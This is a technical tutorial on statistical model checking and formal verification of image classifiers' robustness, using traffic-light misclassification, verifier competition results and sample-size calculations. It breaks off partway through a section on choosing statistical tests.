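# Statistical Model Checking of Deep Neural Networks: Extreme Outputs and Stability Under Small Input Changes

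## What statistical model checking is and what it can say about a neural network

Statistical model checking (SMC) is a method for deciding whether a system meets a stated property often enough. The analyst runs the system on many random samples, counts the runs that break the property, and applies a statistical test with stated error rates. Computer scientists developed SMC for protocols, circuits and other systems with random behaviour, and some have since applied it to neural networks. One reason for their interest is a result in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017), where changing a single pixel in a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light led the network that won the Nexar traffic light challenge, a public competition, to classify the light as green with 90% confidence. Sampling is much better at showing how easily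 a network's output changes than at showing how bad that output can get.

### Scores, margins and perturbation sets

A classifier is a function from pixels to scores. The Nexar network takes an image of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, 37,632 numbers in all, and returns a score for each of three classes: red light, green light, no light. The class with the highest score is its answer. (The 90% confidence above is a score of this kind, rescaled so that the scores add up to one. It has nothing to do with statistical confidence.)

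The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose the network scores an image of a red light 4.1 for red, 1.3 for green and 0.2 for no light. The margin is 2.8. If a change to the image raises the green score to 5.0 and leaves the other scores the same, the margin falls to −0.9. A negative margin means that the network misclassifies the image.

The perturbation set contains every slightly changed version of an image that the analysis allows, for instance every image that differs from the original in at most one pixel. With 12,544 pixels and about 16.8 million possible colours for each, this set has some 210 billion images. Allowing three changed pixels increases the count to roughly 10^33. The worst-case output is the lowest margin for any image in the set. If it is negative, the image that produces it is a counterexample, a concrete input that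 breaks the property.

The worst case is a fact about the set and the network alone. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed to measure something else. Give every image in the set some probability of turning up, and ask how often an image drawn in this way breaks the property. The law that assigns those probabilities is the input distribution. Writing p for the input distribution and m(x) for the margin of image x, the violation probability is

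$$P_{X \sim p}\big(m(X) \le 0\big),$$

the chance that an image X drawn from p has a margin of zero or less. (Webb and colleagues count a tie between two classes as a violation.)

### From exhaustive checking to sampling

Model checking dates to 1981 papers by Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, by Joseph Sifakis in France. The three later shared a *Turing Lecture* on the subject. The engineer supplies an abstract model of a design, such as a chip, and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time (for example, "every request eventually gets an answer"). An algorithm determines whether the model satisfies the specification and, if it does not, returns an execution that shows the fault. The basic algorithm searches every state the system can reach, and the number of states multiplies with each added component,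 a difficulty engineers call the state explosion problem.

Systems that behave randomly need probabilistic specifications. If a channel sometimes loses messages, it makes little sense to require that every message arrive, but we can require that a message arrive with probability at least 0.99. Probabilistic model checkers compute such probabilities numerically from the state space, so state-space explosion limits them too.

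*Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) proposed a procedure that avoids exploring the state space and needs only a way to generate sample runs. It checks each run against the property, then uses acceptance sampling to decide whether the probability of satisfying the property is above a threshold. Factories use the same technique to judge a whole batch of goods from a few items. The user sets two error bounds, one on rejecting a property that holds and one on accepting a property that fails. When the true probability is almost exactly at the threshold, no practical number of runs is enough to determine which side it is on, so the user also sets an indifference region around the threshold, within which either answer is acceptable.

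One of the test's error bounds limits the chance of rejecting the property given that it holds. Younes and Simmons first define the bound this way, but then make the easy mistake of restating it as a limit on the chance that the property holds given that the test has rejected it. The test alone can't establish that second limit, which also depends on how likely the property was thought to be before any sampling.

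Two years later, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, used sampling to estimate the probability itself. Their main experiment used the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork per philosopher, and each needs two forks to eat. The property was that, with probability one, somebody eventually eats whenever a philosopher is hungry. For three philosophers, PRISM, an exhaustive tool, finished in under half a second, while the sampler took 35 seconds. For 25 philosophers, the model had about 10^24 states, and PRISM took 41 minutes while the sampler took nine. PRISM ran out of memory from 30 philosophers onward, but the sampler handled 100 in a little over two hours.

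The sampler scales because the number of runs depends only on the required accuracy and reliability of the estimate, not on the number of states. Hérault and colleagues asked for an estimate within 0.01 of the truth, with one chance in ten billion of a larger error. But the property requires a probability of exactly 1, which an estimate with that accuracy cannot distinguish from 0.995, so part of the sampler's advantage came from checking a weaker property. PRISM now offers both sampling and the ordinary method, and its manual page *Statistical Model Checking* recommends sampling for very large models on which the ordinary method is infeasible.

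Later surveys consolidated the field, including one by Gul Agha and Karl Palmskog (2018) and *Statistical model checking* by Legay, Lukina and colleagues (2019). Legay and colleagues date the field from 2002 and divide it into qualitative and quantitative SMC. Qualitative SMC tests whether the probability that a system satisfies a property reaches a given threshold, which is the problem Younes and Simmons addressed. Quantitative SMC estimates that probability, typically as an interval with a confidence level, meaning how often the interval would contain the true probability if the procedure were repeated on fresh samples.

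Researchers now ask both the qualitative and the quantitative question about classifiers. *BaB-prob* (2025) addresses the qualitative one by deciding whether a network keeps the desired margin with probability at least 0.95 when a little Gaussian noise is added to a correctly classified image. A network that passes this test can still miss that margin on up to one noisy image in twenty. Webb and colleagues address the quantitative question by reporting the probability of a violation, which readers can compare with the threshold their application requires.

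*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed existing tools and found that many compute confidence intervals with textbook approximations, which miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level permits. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) extended SMC from estimating probabilities and averages to estimating quantiles, such as the value that 99% of outcomes stay below. This brings SMC closer to extreme outputs, but such a quantile still leaves out the highest 1% of outcomes.

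### When the system is a trained classifier

Legay, Delahaye and Bensalem, in *Statistical Model Checking*, require that a system can be executed and that its executions follow a definite probability law. They exclude systems that also make choices without assigned probabilities, because nothing specifies how often a simulation should take each option.

A neural network easily meets the requirement of executability. One execution is one pass of an image through the network, and the sampler does not need to know anything about the layers inside. The requirement of a probability law is harder to meet. A lossy channel drops messages at some rate even when nobody is testing it, but a trained classifier is usually deterministic and gives the same image the same scores every time, so it has no failure rate of its own. (Language models that pick each word at random are an exception.) All the randomness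 comes from the inputs the analyst draws. Legay, Delahaye and Bensalem exclude choices that have no probability, and "some image in the perturbation set" is such a choice. The analyst can meet the requirement by supplying an input distribution, and the resulting violation probability describes the network and the distribution together.

That choice can greatly change the violation probability, even for the same network. Suppose the network misclassifies exactly one of the 210 billion one-pixel variants of a photograph. If the analyst draws all variants with equal probability, the violation probability is about five in a trillion. If the analyst draws only from the roughly 100,000 variants whose changed pixel has each colour channel fully on or fully off, and the misclassified one is among them, the violation probability is about one in 100,000, or two million times higher.

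Some researchers think robustness should be judged over a distribution of inputs. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that practical networks are unlikely to be robust in the worst case, and that because real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions, it is enough for a network to be robust with high probability. Webb and colleagues add that most applications tolerate some risk, and that a car maker who learns only that a counterexample exists can't tell how robust the network is.

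This seems right for rain, sensor noise and dirt on the lens, but it is much less convincing when somebody wants the network to fail. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) presents patches designed to make a detector report the wrong state of a traffic light. The patches are placed directly under the light, where posters often hang. Its tests included two real lights, a mobile unit of the kind used on construction sites and a stationary one. A noise distribution would almost never produce such a patch. Automated vehicles usually combine several kinds of sensor, so fooling the camera network does not necessarily fool the vehicle, but inputs cannot be assumed to be non-adversarial on a street where anyone can put up a poster.

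### Three statements that sound alike

After analysing the one-pixel variants of a photograph, an engineer might write "no input in the set fails", "at most one in a million sampled inputs fails", or "we found no failure". A hurried reader could take any of these statements to mean that the network is safe.

"No input in the set fails" is a claim about all 210 billion images, and it doesn't depend on any probability distribution. If it is true, the reader can rely on the network even against an opponent who knows it perfectly, provided the opponent changes only one pixel of this photograph. The claim doesn't cover changes to two pixels or to other photographs. Establishing it requires either checking every image or formal verification, which is a mathematical proof and is often infeasible for large networks. Random sampling can refute the claim but cannot establish it unless the sample includes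 every image.

The claim that at most one in a million sampled inputs fails is incomplete unless the engineer names the input distribution and the confidence level. A complete version would say that the probability of a violation under this distribution is at most one in a million, according to a procedure that gives a true statement in at least 95% of repetitions. The reader may then treat one in a million as an upper limit on the failure rate wherever the inputs in service resemble the sampled ones. Whether that limit is low enough depends on the use. If the distribution accurately modeled camera frames, a camera taking thirty frames a second could still average one failure every nine hours or so. The bound does not show that failures are absent, or that an attacker, who needs only one, would struggle to find it. If the inputs were sampled uniformly from the one-pixel set, up to 210,000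 images in that set could still fail.

Finding no failures in a test is, by itself, very little evidence that a network is reliable. A network that fails on one draw in a thousand has a better than one in three chance of getting through a thousand draws without a failure. If the test images were a thousand independent draws from a stated distribution, finding no failures gives an upper bound on the violation probability, though a weak one of about three in a thousand at 95% confidence. If the images came from a directed search for bad cases, the result gives no such bound, because the images do not represent any distribution.

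A reported zero deserves the same suspicion. The algorithm of Webb and colleagues returns zero as soon as its running estimate drops below a preset minimum, so its zero means only that the estimate fell below that minimum. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a method that follows only some of the outputs a sequence model can produce, so a zero does not certify that there are no violations, although a non-zero result proves that one exists.

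One failure is much firmer evidence than any number of samples without one. Anyone can rerun the network on the failing image and see it fail again, which disproves the claim that no input in the set fails, whatever the distribution. For the Nexar winner, a red light that the network classified as green disproved that claim, but it did not show how common such images are. The probability of a violation could still be below one in a million, and only sampling or an exhaustive count could determine whether it is.

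## Decide whether a proof is within reach

Sampling a perturbation set is unnecessary if you can prove that no image in it fails, so it makes sense to try formal verification or exhaustive enumeration first. By 2026, verifiers could settle some questions about a network with 138 million parameters but failed on other questions about networks a thousand times smaller.

### How a verifier bounds a network

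Most verifiers target networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron sums its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Bound propagation starts from the range of each input in the perturbation set and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. If the range for the margin lies entirely above zero, the network classifies every image in the set correctly.

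These ranges are often too wide to be useful. For example, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) outputs the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so adding the ranges gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to show that y stays below 1.5. The limit is too high because the calculation ignores that the two neurons are never large at the same time.

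Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. If x is positive, the second neuron is zero, and if x is negative, the first neuron is zero. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds everywhere. On a real network, the verifier keeps splitting until it proves the property on every piece or finds a counterexample. If it runs out of time first, that is not evidence for or against the property.

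Better tools propagate linear bounds instead of plain ranges. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds sum to exactly 1, which proves the property without a split. The verifier α,β-CROWN propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and splits where they remain too loose, as its developers explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

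### Why no method is fast on every network

Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly determine whether a bad output is possible. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to show that the search for a counterexample is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. But the number of on-off patterns can double with every ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs can have up to 2 × 10^90 patterns.

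The search is also NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as anything in NP. The usual proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The network can produce a designated output exactly when such a choice exists. It represents true and false as 1 and 0, but it also accepts fractions. Although the theorem is correct, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found that earlier proofs had overlooked this, so some of their networks could produce the designated output on fractional inputs that matched no choice of true and false.

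Verification remains hard in the worst case even for simple architectures. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows this for networks with two layers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows it for networks only four neurons wide. But many particular cases are easy. In the 2026 competition, four tools even solved all 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems, where half of each network is used to reject fractions.

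### Where the boundary lay in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool solves an instance by proving the property or by producing a valid counterexample. In 2026 α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Its results on five of the benchmarks show how much its success varied between them.

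| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (photographs) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Two other tools, Vibecheck and PyRAT, also solved every ACAS Xu instance. The benchmark checks four properties on each of 45 networks and six more on one network each. When researchers first tried to verify these properties, some took days and some never finished, but in 2026 many took a second or two. The networks are small, with 300 neurons and, more importantly, only five inputs. A verifier can divide a five-dimensional input space into boxes and check each one separately, but this approach is hopeless for an image with thousands of pixels.

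VGG-16 has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, 15 of them in under half a minute each. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which probably depends more on how much of the input may vary and how many neurons can switch on or off as a result. The VGG-16 instances range from a change to a single pixel to a bounded change to all 150,528 colour values. The benchmark's designer picked the images and pixels at random, and each instance fixes in advance which pixels may change, so a proof for one pixel doesn't cover changes to any of the other 50,175.

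The 80% success rate on CIFAR-100 is for difficult images, because the designers left out those that a basic verifier could already prove. Selection matters even more for the "challenging certified training" set. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, and only 5% of these runs timed out. The designer then chose ten images per network, of which three had timed out and three had taken at least 100 seconds. The success rate on the chosen images was 63.3%. The 5% timeout rate is a better guide to what to expect from a typical image. Even that rate is optimistic for other networks, because developers had trained these to be easy to verify, which made them less accurate. One of them classifies 57% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify only 35%.

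The tools also solved 80% of the traffic-sign instances, but only by finding counterexamples, and they proved none. These instances come from three compact networks, most of whose weights can only be +1 or −1, with three random images per network and five perturbation sizes. For an engineer who needs assurance, this result is less useful than the 80% solved for CIFAR-100.

None of these results extends to every input, since each new photograph needs a new proof. Proofs for large transformers are even further out of reach. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence so far because the designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so false proofs would have been hard to detect. Ladner and colleagues also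 penalised ACT for ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples elsewhere.

For text, the number of possible inputs is also an obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that this number grows exponentially with the text's length, and that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens.

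### Changes to a few pixels

The one-pixel change that turned the red light green is a kind of perturbation that verifiers handle poorly. Bound propagation works on convex sets, which contain every point on the straight line between any two of their members. Suppose one image has a changed pixel in the top left corner and another has one in the bottom right. Their average has two changed pixels, so it falls outside the one-pixel set, which is therefore not convex. Drawing a box around the set doesn't help, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) explain in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, because any pixel might be the one that changes. The box therefore contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

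If we fix the positions of the changed pixels, their possible colours form an ordinary box, and a single proof can cover all of them. The obstacle is the number of possible sets of positions. According to *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026), an image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels. An image of the size the Nexar network takes has about 2.6 × 10^18, roughly a million times as many.

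Calzone, a verifier that Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, reduces the work by checking larger sets of pixels that each contain many small ones. For example, four pixels A, B, C and D form six pairs, and the three triples ABC, ABD and BCD contain all six. Such a collection of triples is called a covering design. If the network withstands any change to the three pixels of each triple, it withstands any change to a pair. The check on a triple is stricter than necessary, so it can fail even though every pair inside is safe. Calzone then divides the failed set into smaller ones, and it uses an exact solver for sets of the minimum size.

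Its successors choose the sets better or tighten the bounds. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) presents CoVerD, which can use more efficient coverings. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then sped up CoVerD on its hardest benchmarks by factors of 1.24 to 7.07, using the fact that the worst few-pixel change to a linear function is easy to compute. If t pixels may change, one finds the most that each pixel could lower the function and adds up the t largest of these amounts.

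FocusBranch can also start from partial sets. For example, it might fix two of the five changed pixels and let the other three be anywhere. If the bound holds, every five-pixel set that contains those two is safe. With a limit of half an hour for most images, FocusBranch proved 99.8% of its test cases for three pixels, 98.8% for four, 86.6% for five and 57% for six. These percentages exclude cases where an attack had already found a counterexample, since no proof was possible for them. At five pixels, this excluded 318 of 1,058 correctly classified cases. Most of the images were also small and greyscale. Deng and colleagues tested no more than three changed pixels on the largest network, which has about 35,000 neurons, and on the only network that takes colour images.

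### Counting the cases

Enumeration needs only a finite set of perturbations and enough computing time. It also runs the network itself, so it avoids the small rounding differences that can make a proof about exact arithmetic invalid for the deployed network.

VGG-16 takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, and we assume that the hardware evaluates 10,000 of them a second. If one pixel may take any of eight extreme colours, with red, green and blue each fully on or fully off, there are 50,176 × 8 = 401,408 cases, and testing them all takes about 40 seconds. If two pixels change, there are about 1.26 billion pairs of positions with 64 colour combinations each, or about 8 × 10^10 cases, which take 93 days. If only one pixel changes but may take any of the 16.8 million colours in a 24-bit image, there are about 8.4 × 10^11 cases, which take 2.7 years.

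A proof could be much faster for that last question. Trying every colour at one position takes 28 minutes at this speed, while the quickest VGG-16 proofs took about nine seconds. If a verifier could verify the full colour range of any pixel in nine seconds, it would finish the whole photograph in a little over five days. Checking every pair of pixels, at nine seconds per pair, would take about 360 years.

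The 40-second run tries only eight of the 16.8 million possible colours per pixel, so it leaves almost every colour unchecked. It uses extreme colours because a linear function always has its lowest value at an extreme, but a network is not linear. If we subtract 0.2 from the output of the earlier two-neuron example and treat the result as a margin, that margin is 0.8 at both ends of the range and −0.2 in the middle, so checking only the ends would miss the failure. Similarly, a network might withstand pure red and pure black at some position but fail on a dull brown.

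### Prove or enumerate first, then sample the rest

A quick attack is a sensible first step, since a counterexample would rule out a proof. If the attack finds nothing, the analyst can estimate the enumeration time by dividing the number of cases by the evaluation speed, and enumerate the cases if that time is acceptable. The one-pixel question for a Nexar image, with its 210 billion cases, would take 244 days on one such machine but about two and a half days on a hundred. If enumeration is too slow, the analyst can next try a verifier with a fixed time limit.

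A partial result is still worth keeping. Suppose that a verifier clears some pixel positions and times out on the others, and let R be the part of the perturbation set that remains open. Failures can occur only in R, so the violation probability is

$$P\big(m(X) \le 0\big) = P(X \in R)\cdot P\big(m(X) \le 0 \mid X \in R\big).$$

If the cleared part carries nine tenths of the probability, and sampling from R shows with 95% confidence that at most one in a thousand inputs there fails, the violation probability for the whole set is at most one in ten thousand, with the same confidence. All the samples should come from R, since a draw from the cleared part cannot fail. Sampling does not bound the worst case, so a single image in R could still have a negative margin no matter how much of the set the verifier has cleared, unless the analyst can bound the margin on R in another way, such as with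 a Lipschitz constant (a limit on how fast the output can change).

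## State the property and the input distribution

Before sampling, the analyst has to write down what counts as a failure and how likely each input is. Choosing the probabilities is harder than defining a failure, which is usually easy.

### Output bounds and stability

An output bound limits how high one of the network's outputs may go. Let S be the perturbation set, f(x) the output for input x, and c the limit. We can require the output to stay below c for every input in S,

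$$f(x) < c \quad \text{for all } x \in S,$$

or for nearly all of them,

$$P_{X \sim p}\big(f(X) \ge c\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where p is the input distribution and ε is the largest violation probability the analyst will accept.

Stability requires the margin m(x) to stay positive, either for all x in S or with probability at least 1 − ε, so that P(m(X) ≤ 0) ≤ ε. This is an output bound with f(x) = −m(x) and c = 0, so any method that bounds outputs can also test stability.

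An output bound and stability are different requirements on a network. Suppose a network gives a red light a score of 4.1 for red and 1.3 for green, and a perturbation raises the green score to 3.9. The network still classifies the light as red, with a margin of 0.2, but the green score exceeds a bound of 2. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) has separate templates for how far the class probabilities move and whether the class changes. An engineer needs an output bound if another component uses the scores, and stability if only the final class is used.

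### Around one image or across all images

The properties so far have been local, meaning they concern changed versions of one photograph. A global property covers a whole population of images. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, state a strict version, in which any two inputs within a fixed distance of each other must receive the same class. No useful classifier can meet this requirement. A photograph of a red light can be turned into a photograph of a green light one pixel at a time. A network that classifies both photographs correctly must change its answer at some step, so two images that differ by a single pixel receive different classes.

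Most of the images along the way are patchworks that no camera would produce, which is a good reason to weight images by how likely they are. Mangal and colleagues do this with a property of pairs. Draw two inputs x and x′ independently from the distribution D of real-world inputs, and keep the pair only if the inputs are within a distance δ of each other. The network is probabilistically robust if

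$$P_{x,x' \sim D}\Big(\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le L\,\|x'-x\| \;\Big|\; \|x'-x\| \le \delta\Big) \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where f(x) is now the whole list of scores and L is a Lipschitz constant. With L = 2, for example, two images that are 0.1 apart may have scores at most 0.2 apart, and all but a fraction ε of the close pairs must satisfy this.

The definition does not depend on the correct class, so a network that gave every image the same scores would satisfy it. It is also hard to test on photographs, because almost no two independently drawn street scenes are nearly identical, so the analyst would have to discard almost every pair. Mangal and colleagues were still implementing their algorithm when they published it. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists an alternative that averages the local probability over many photographs and is easier to sample.

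### A red light with k recoloured pixels

One input distribution starts with a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a red light that the network classifies correctly. Each sample recolours k of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, chosen uniformly at random, with each new colour drawn uniformly from the 16.8 million available.

Fixing the number of changed pixels at k is better than drawing uniformly from all images with at most k changed pixels. For k = 3, images with three changed pixels outnumber those with fewer by about 280 billion to one, so uniform sampling would almost never produce an image with only one or two changed pixels.

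Now let k = 1, and suppose the network fails exactly when the changed pixel is one of 20 inside the lamp and its new colour is in a range of dull browns that makes up 1% of all colours. The table weights these failures in three ways. All its numbers are invented for illustration.

| Source of the change | Chance of hitting one of the 20 pixels | Chance of a failing brown | Violation probability |
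|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Sensor noise | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 250 million |
| Dirt on the lens | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |

Sensor noise affects all positions equally but rarely turns bright red into brown. Dirt is often brown, though we assume that it lands on the lamp only half as often as it would under a uniform choice. The failing images and the worst-case output are the same in every row, but the violation probability is 25,000 times higher for dirt than for sensor noise. If the requirement is at most one failure in a million, the network passes under sensor noise and fails under both dirt and the uniform choice.

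### Which distribution to choose

The simplest choice is uniform noise in a box, which shifts every colour value independently by up to a fixed amount. A single number specifies the box, and many verifiers work on the same box, so the analyst can compare sampling results with proofs. But no camera produces such noise. Gaussian noise, in which small errors are more common than large ones, is a better model of a sensor's electronics, but it has no upper limit, so the analyst has to cut it off to keep it inside the perturbation set.

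The choice between uniform and Gaussian noise matters most when the noise is strong. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 229 trained models, tested an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With noise of size 0.03, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the network still correctly classified the images it had originally got right 97.64% of the time under uniform noise and 96.16% under Gaussian noise. At size 0.12, the figures were 47.07% and 30.6%. Part of this gap may arise because the two kinds of noise differ in average strength at the same nominal size.

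Few-pixel noise is a suitable model of dead or stuck sensor pixels, and it matches the one-pixel change that fooled the Nexar network. It is a poor model of real dirt, which is usually out of focus and darkens a whole patch. The definition of the property should also make clear whether it counts pixels or colour values. Izza and Marques-Silva define L0 distance as the number of features that differ, so if the features are colour values, recolouring one pixel can count as three changes.

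Rotation, blur and brightness changes can alter almost every pixel and still leave the image easy for a person to read. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) treats each change as a function with a parameter, such as the angle of rotation, and draws the parameter at random. This suits cases such as a car camera shaking on a bumpy road, and the analyst needs to choose a distribution for only a few numbers instead of 150,528 colour values.

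PRoA certifies an image if it can show, at a chosen confidence level, that fewer than 5% of the random changes would alter the network's answer. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was 76.8% accurate on images randomly rotated by up to 35 degrees either way. But PRoA certified only 32% of the images, and the network classified only 26.9% correctly at every angle in a grid search. Average accuracy can be this high even though most images fail at some angles. PRoA's test is also stricter than its definition, because it counts a rotation as a failure whenever any class probability moves by at least half the gap between the top two probabilities, even if the answer stays the same.

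Snow and haze are hard to describe with a formula, but the analyst can train a generative model on examples and sample from it. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, develops such models and includes traffic signs among the test cases. The violation probability then depends on how good the generative model is, and weather missing from its training data may get almost no probability.

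If the true distribution is unknown, Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard one, but the illustrative table shows how misleading a stand-in can be. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes specifying a set of plausible distributions and reporting the result for the least favourable one. If the set contained the three in the table, the reported violation probability would be 1 in 10,000, the figure for dirt. If the set contained every possible distribution, the result would be the worst case, since one of those distributions puts all its probability on a single failing image. The set can also include noise that depends on the image, such as stronger noise in dark areas. Wang and colleagues search only among mixtures of Gaussian distributions, and the search may miss the least favourable one, so the true figure could be worse than reported.

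### Average case or worst case

Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, add to the argument that most real faults are random. They argue that training is random too, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. This argument seems weak, because verifiers have proved that the ACAS Xu networks, which were also trained, satisfy many of their properties on every input those properties cover. Zhao gives a more practical reason. Safety engineers already work with failure rates, such as failures per hour or, for an emergency shutdown system, failures per demand, and a violation probability can be used to calculate such a rate. Zhao associates worst-case robustness with security rather than safety.

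Cardelli and colleagues object that safety-critical applications typically require a worst-case analysis, and that adversarial inputs often fill a negligible share of the input space, so random samples would rarely hit one. Their method samples the weights of a Bayesian network, whose weights are random, and uses a formal verifier to check whether any failing input exists for each sampled network. The resulting probability is over the weights, and the analysis of the inputs remains worst-case.

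Both sides can accept that failing inputs are rare, which follows partly from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. They disagree about whether rare failures matter. Rare failures clearly matter if an attacker is searching for them, and even without an attacker they add up across many cars. Suppose every frame has one noisy pixel and is misread with the violation probability that the table gives for sensor noise. If 100,000 cars each face a red light for ten minutes a day at 30 frames a second, together they will misread about seven frames a day.

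Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, take an intermediate position, in which a network should withstand all but a small fraction ρ of perturbations. In place of the maximum output they use the ρ-essential supremum, the smallest number that the output exceeds with probability at most ρ:

$$u(\rho) = \inf\{u : P_{X \sim p}(f(X) > u) \le \rho\}.$$

With ρ = 0.01, the highest 1% of outputs can exceed this bound by any amount. With ρ = 0, the bound equals the true maximum if the perturbation set is finite and every image in it has nonzero probability.

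Allowing a small tolerance makes the problem much easier. Robey and colleagues studied two classes of Gaussian data in d dimensions and compared the error of the best linear classifier at tolerance ρ with the lowest error possible without perturbations. The gap between these errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for any fixed ρ above 0 and up to 1/2, but does not shrink for ρ = 0. We therefore can't assume that a network that withstands 99.9% of perturbations is close to withstanding all of them. A tolerance also helps verifiers. *PROVEN* (2018) reports that relaxing the guarantee from certainty to 99.99% improved robustness certificates by up to about 75%.

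A trained network's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. In *PRBench*, the ordinarily trained network scored 97.64% under uniform noise but 0% under the strongest attack. Training on randomly perturbed images raised the noise score to 99.12% and left the attack score at 0%. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbations an attack can find, raised the noise score to 99.63% and the attack score to 46.34%, but it reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 94.85% to 83.83%.

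Rankings can also depend on which images the evaluators count. Robey and colleagues found that their training method left 88.55% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly classified under at least 99% of perturbations, compared with 82.32% for standard adversarial training. PRBench criticised them for including images that the network misclassified even without perturbation. When it excluded those images, adversarial training scored 98.01% and Robey and colleagues' method scored 92.56%. The change of denominator is enough to reverse the ranking. Dividing Robey and colleagues' own figures by each network's accuracy on unperturbed images gives about 94% for their method and 98% for adversarial training. For a traffic-light network, counting all images seems safer, since misreading an unperturbed red light is also a failure.

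The ranking of two networks can also reverse between random noise and attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) modified adversarial training to give less weight to the most extreme perturbations. On CIFAR-10, under strong random noise, the resulting network scored higher than one trained with standard adversarial training (80.62% versus 77.03%), but under attack it scored lower (32.53% versus 45.80%). The attack scores are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy, because an attack can miss failures.

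## Choose a test and the number of samples

Once the property and the input distribution are fixed, each sample violates the property with some unknown probability, which we call q because p already stands for the input distribution. At 99% confidence, estimating q to within one percentage point takes about 26,500 samples, but ruling out a q of 1% can take as few as 459. Choosing a test that establishes only what the analyst needs to know can therefore save many samples. All the tests below assume independent samples from one distribution.

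### Estimating the violation probability

Suppose k of n samples fail. The obvious estimate of q is k/n, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this estimate is too high by ε or more. For any positive number t, the estimate is that far off exactly when the quantity e^{t(k−nq)} reaches e^{tnε}. A quantity that is never negative reaches a level c with probability at most its average divided by c. The average here is a product with one factor per sample, and Hoeffding showed that no factor exceeds e^{t²/8}. Therefore

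$$P\big(k/n - q \ge \varepsilon\big) \le e^{\,nt^2/8 \,-\, tn\varepsilon}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals e^{−2nε²}. The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so the chance of either error is at most 2e^{−2nε²}. If δ is the error probability we are willing to accept, we need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01, and the test needs n = 26,492 samples. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases n only to 38,005, but halving ε quadruples n.

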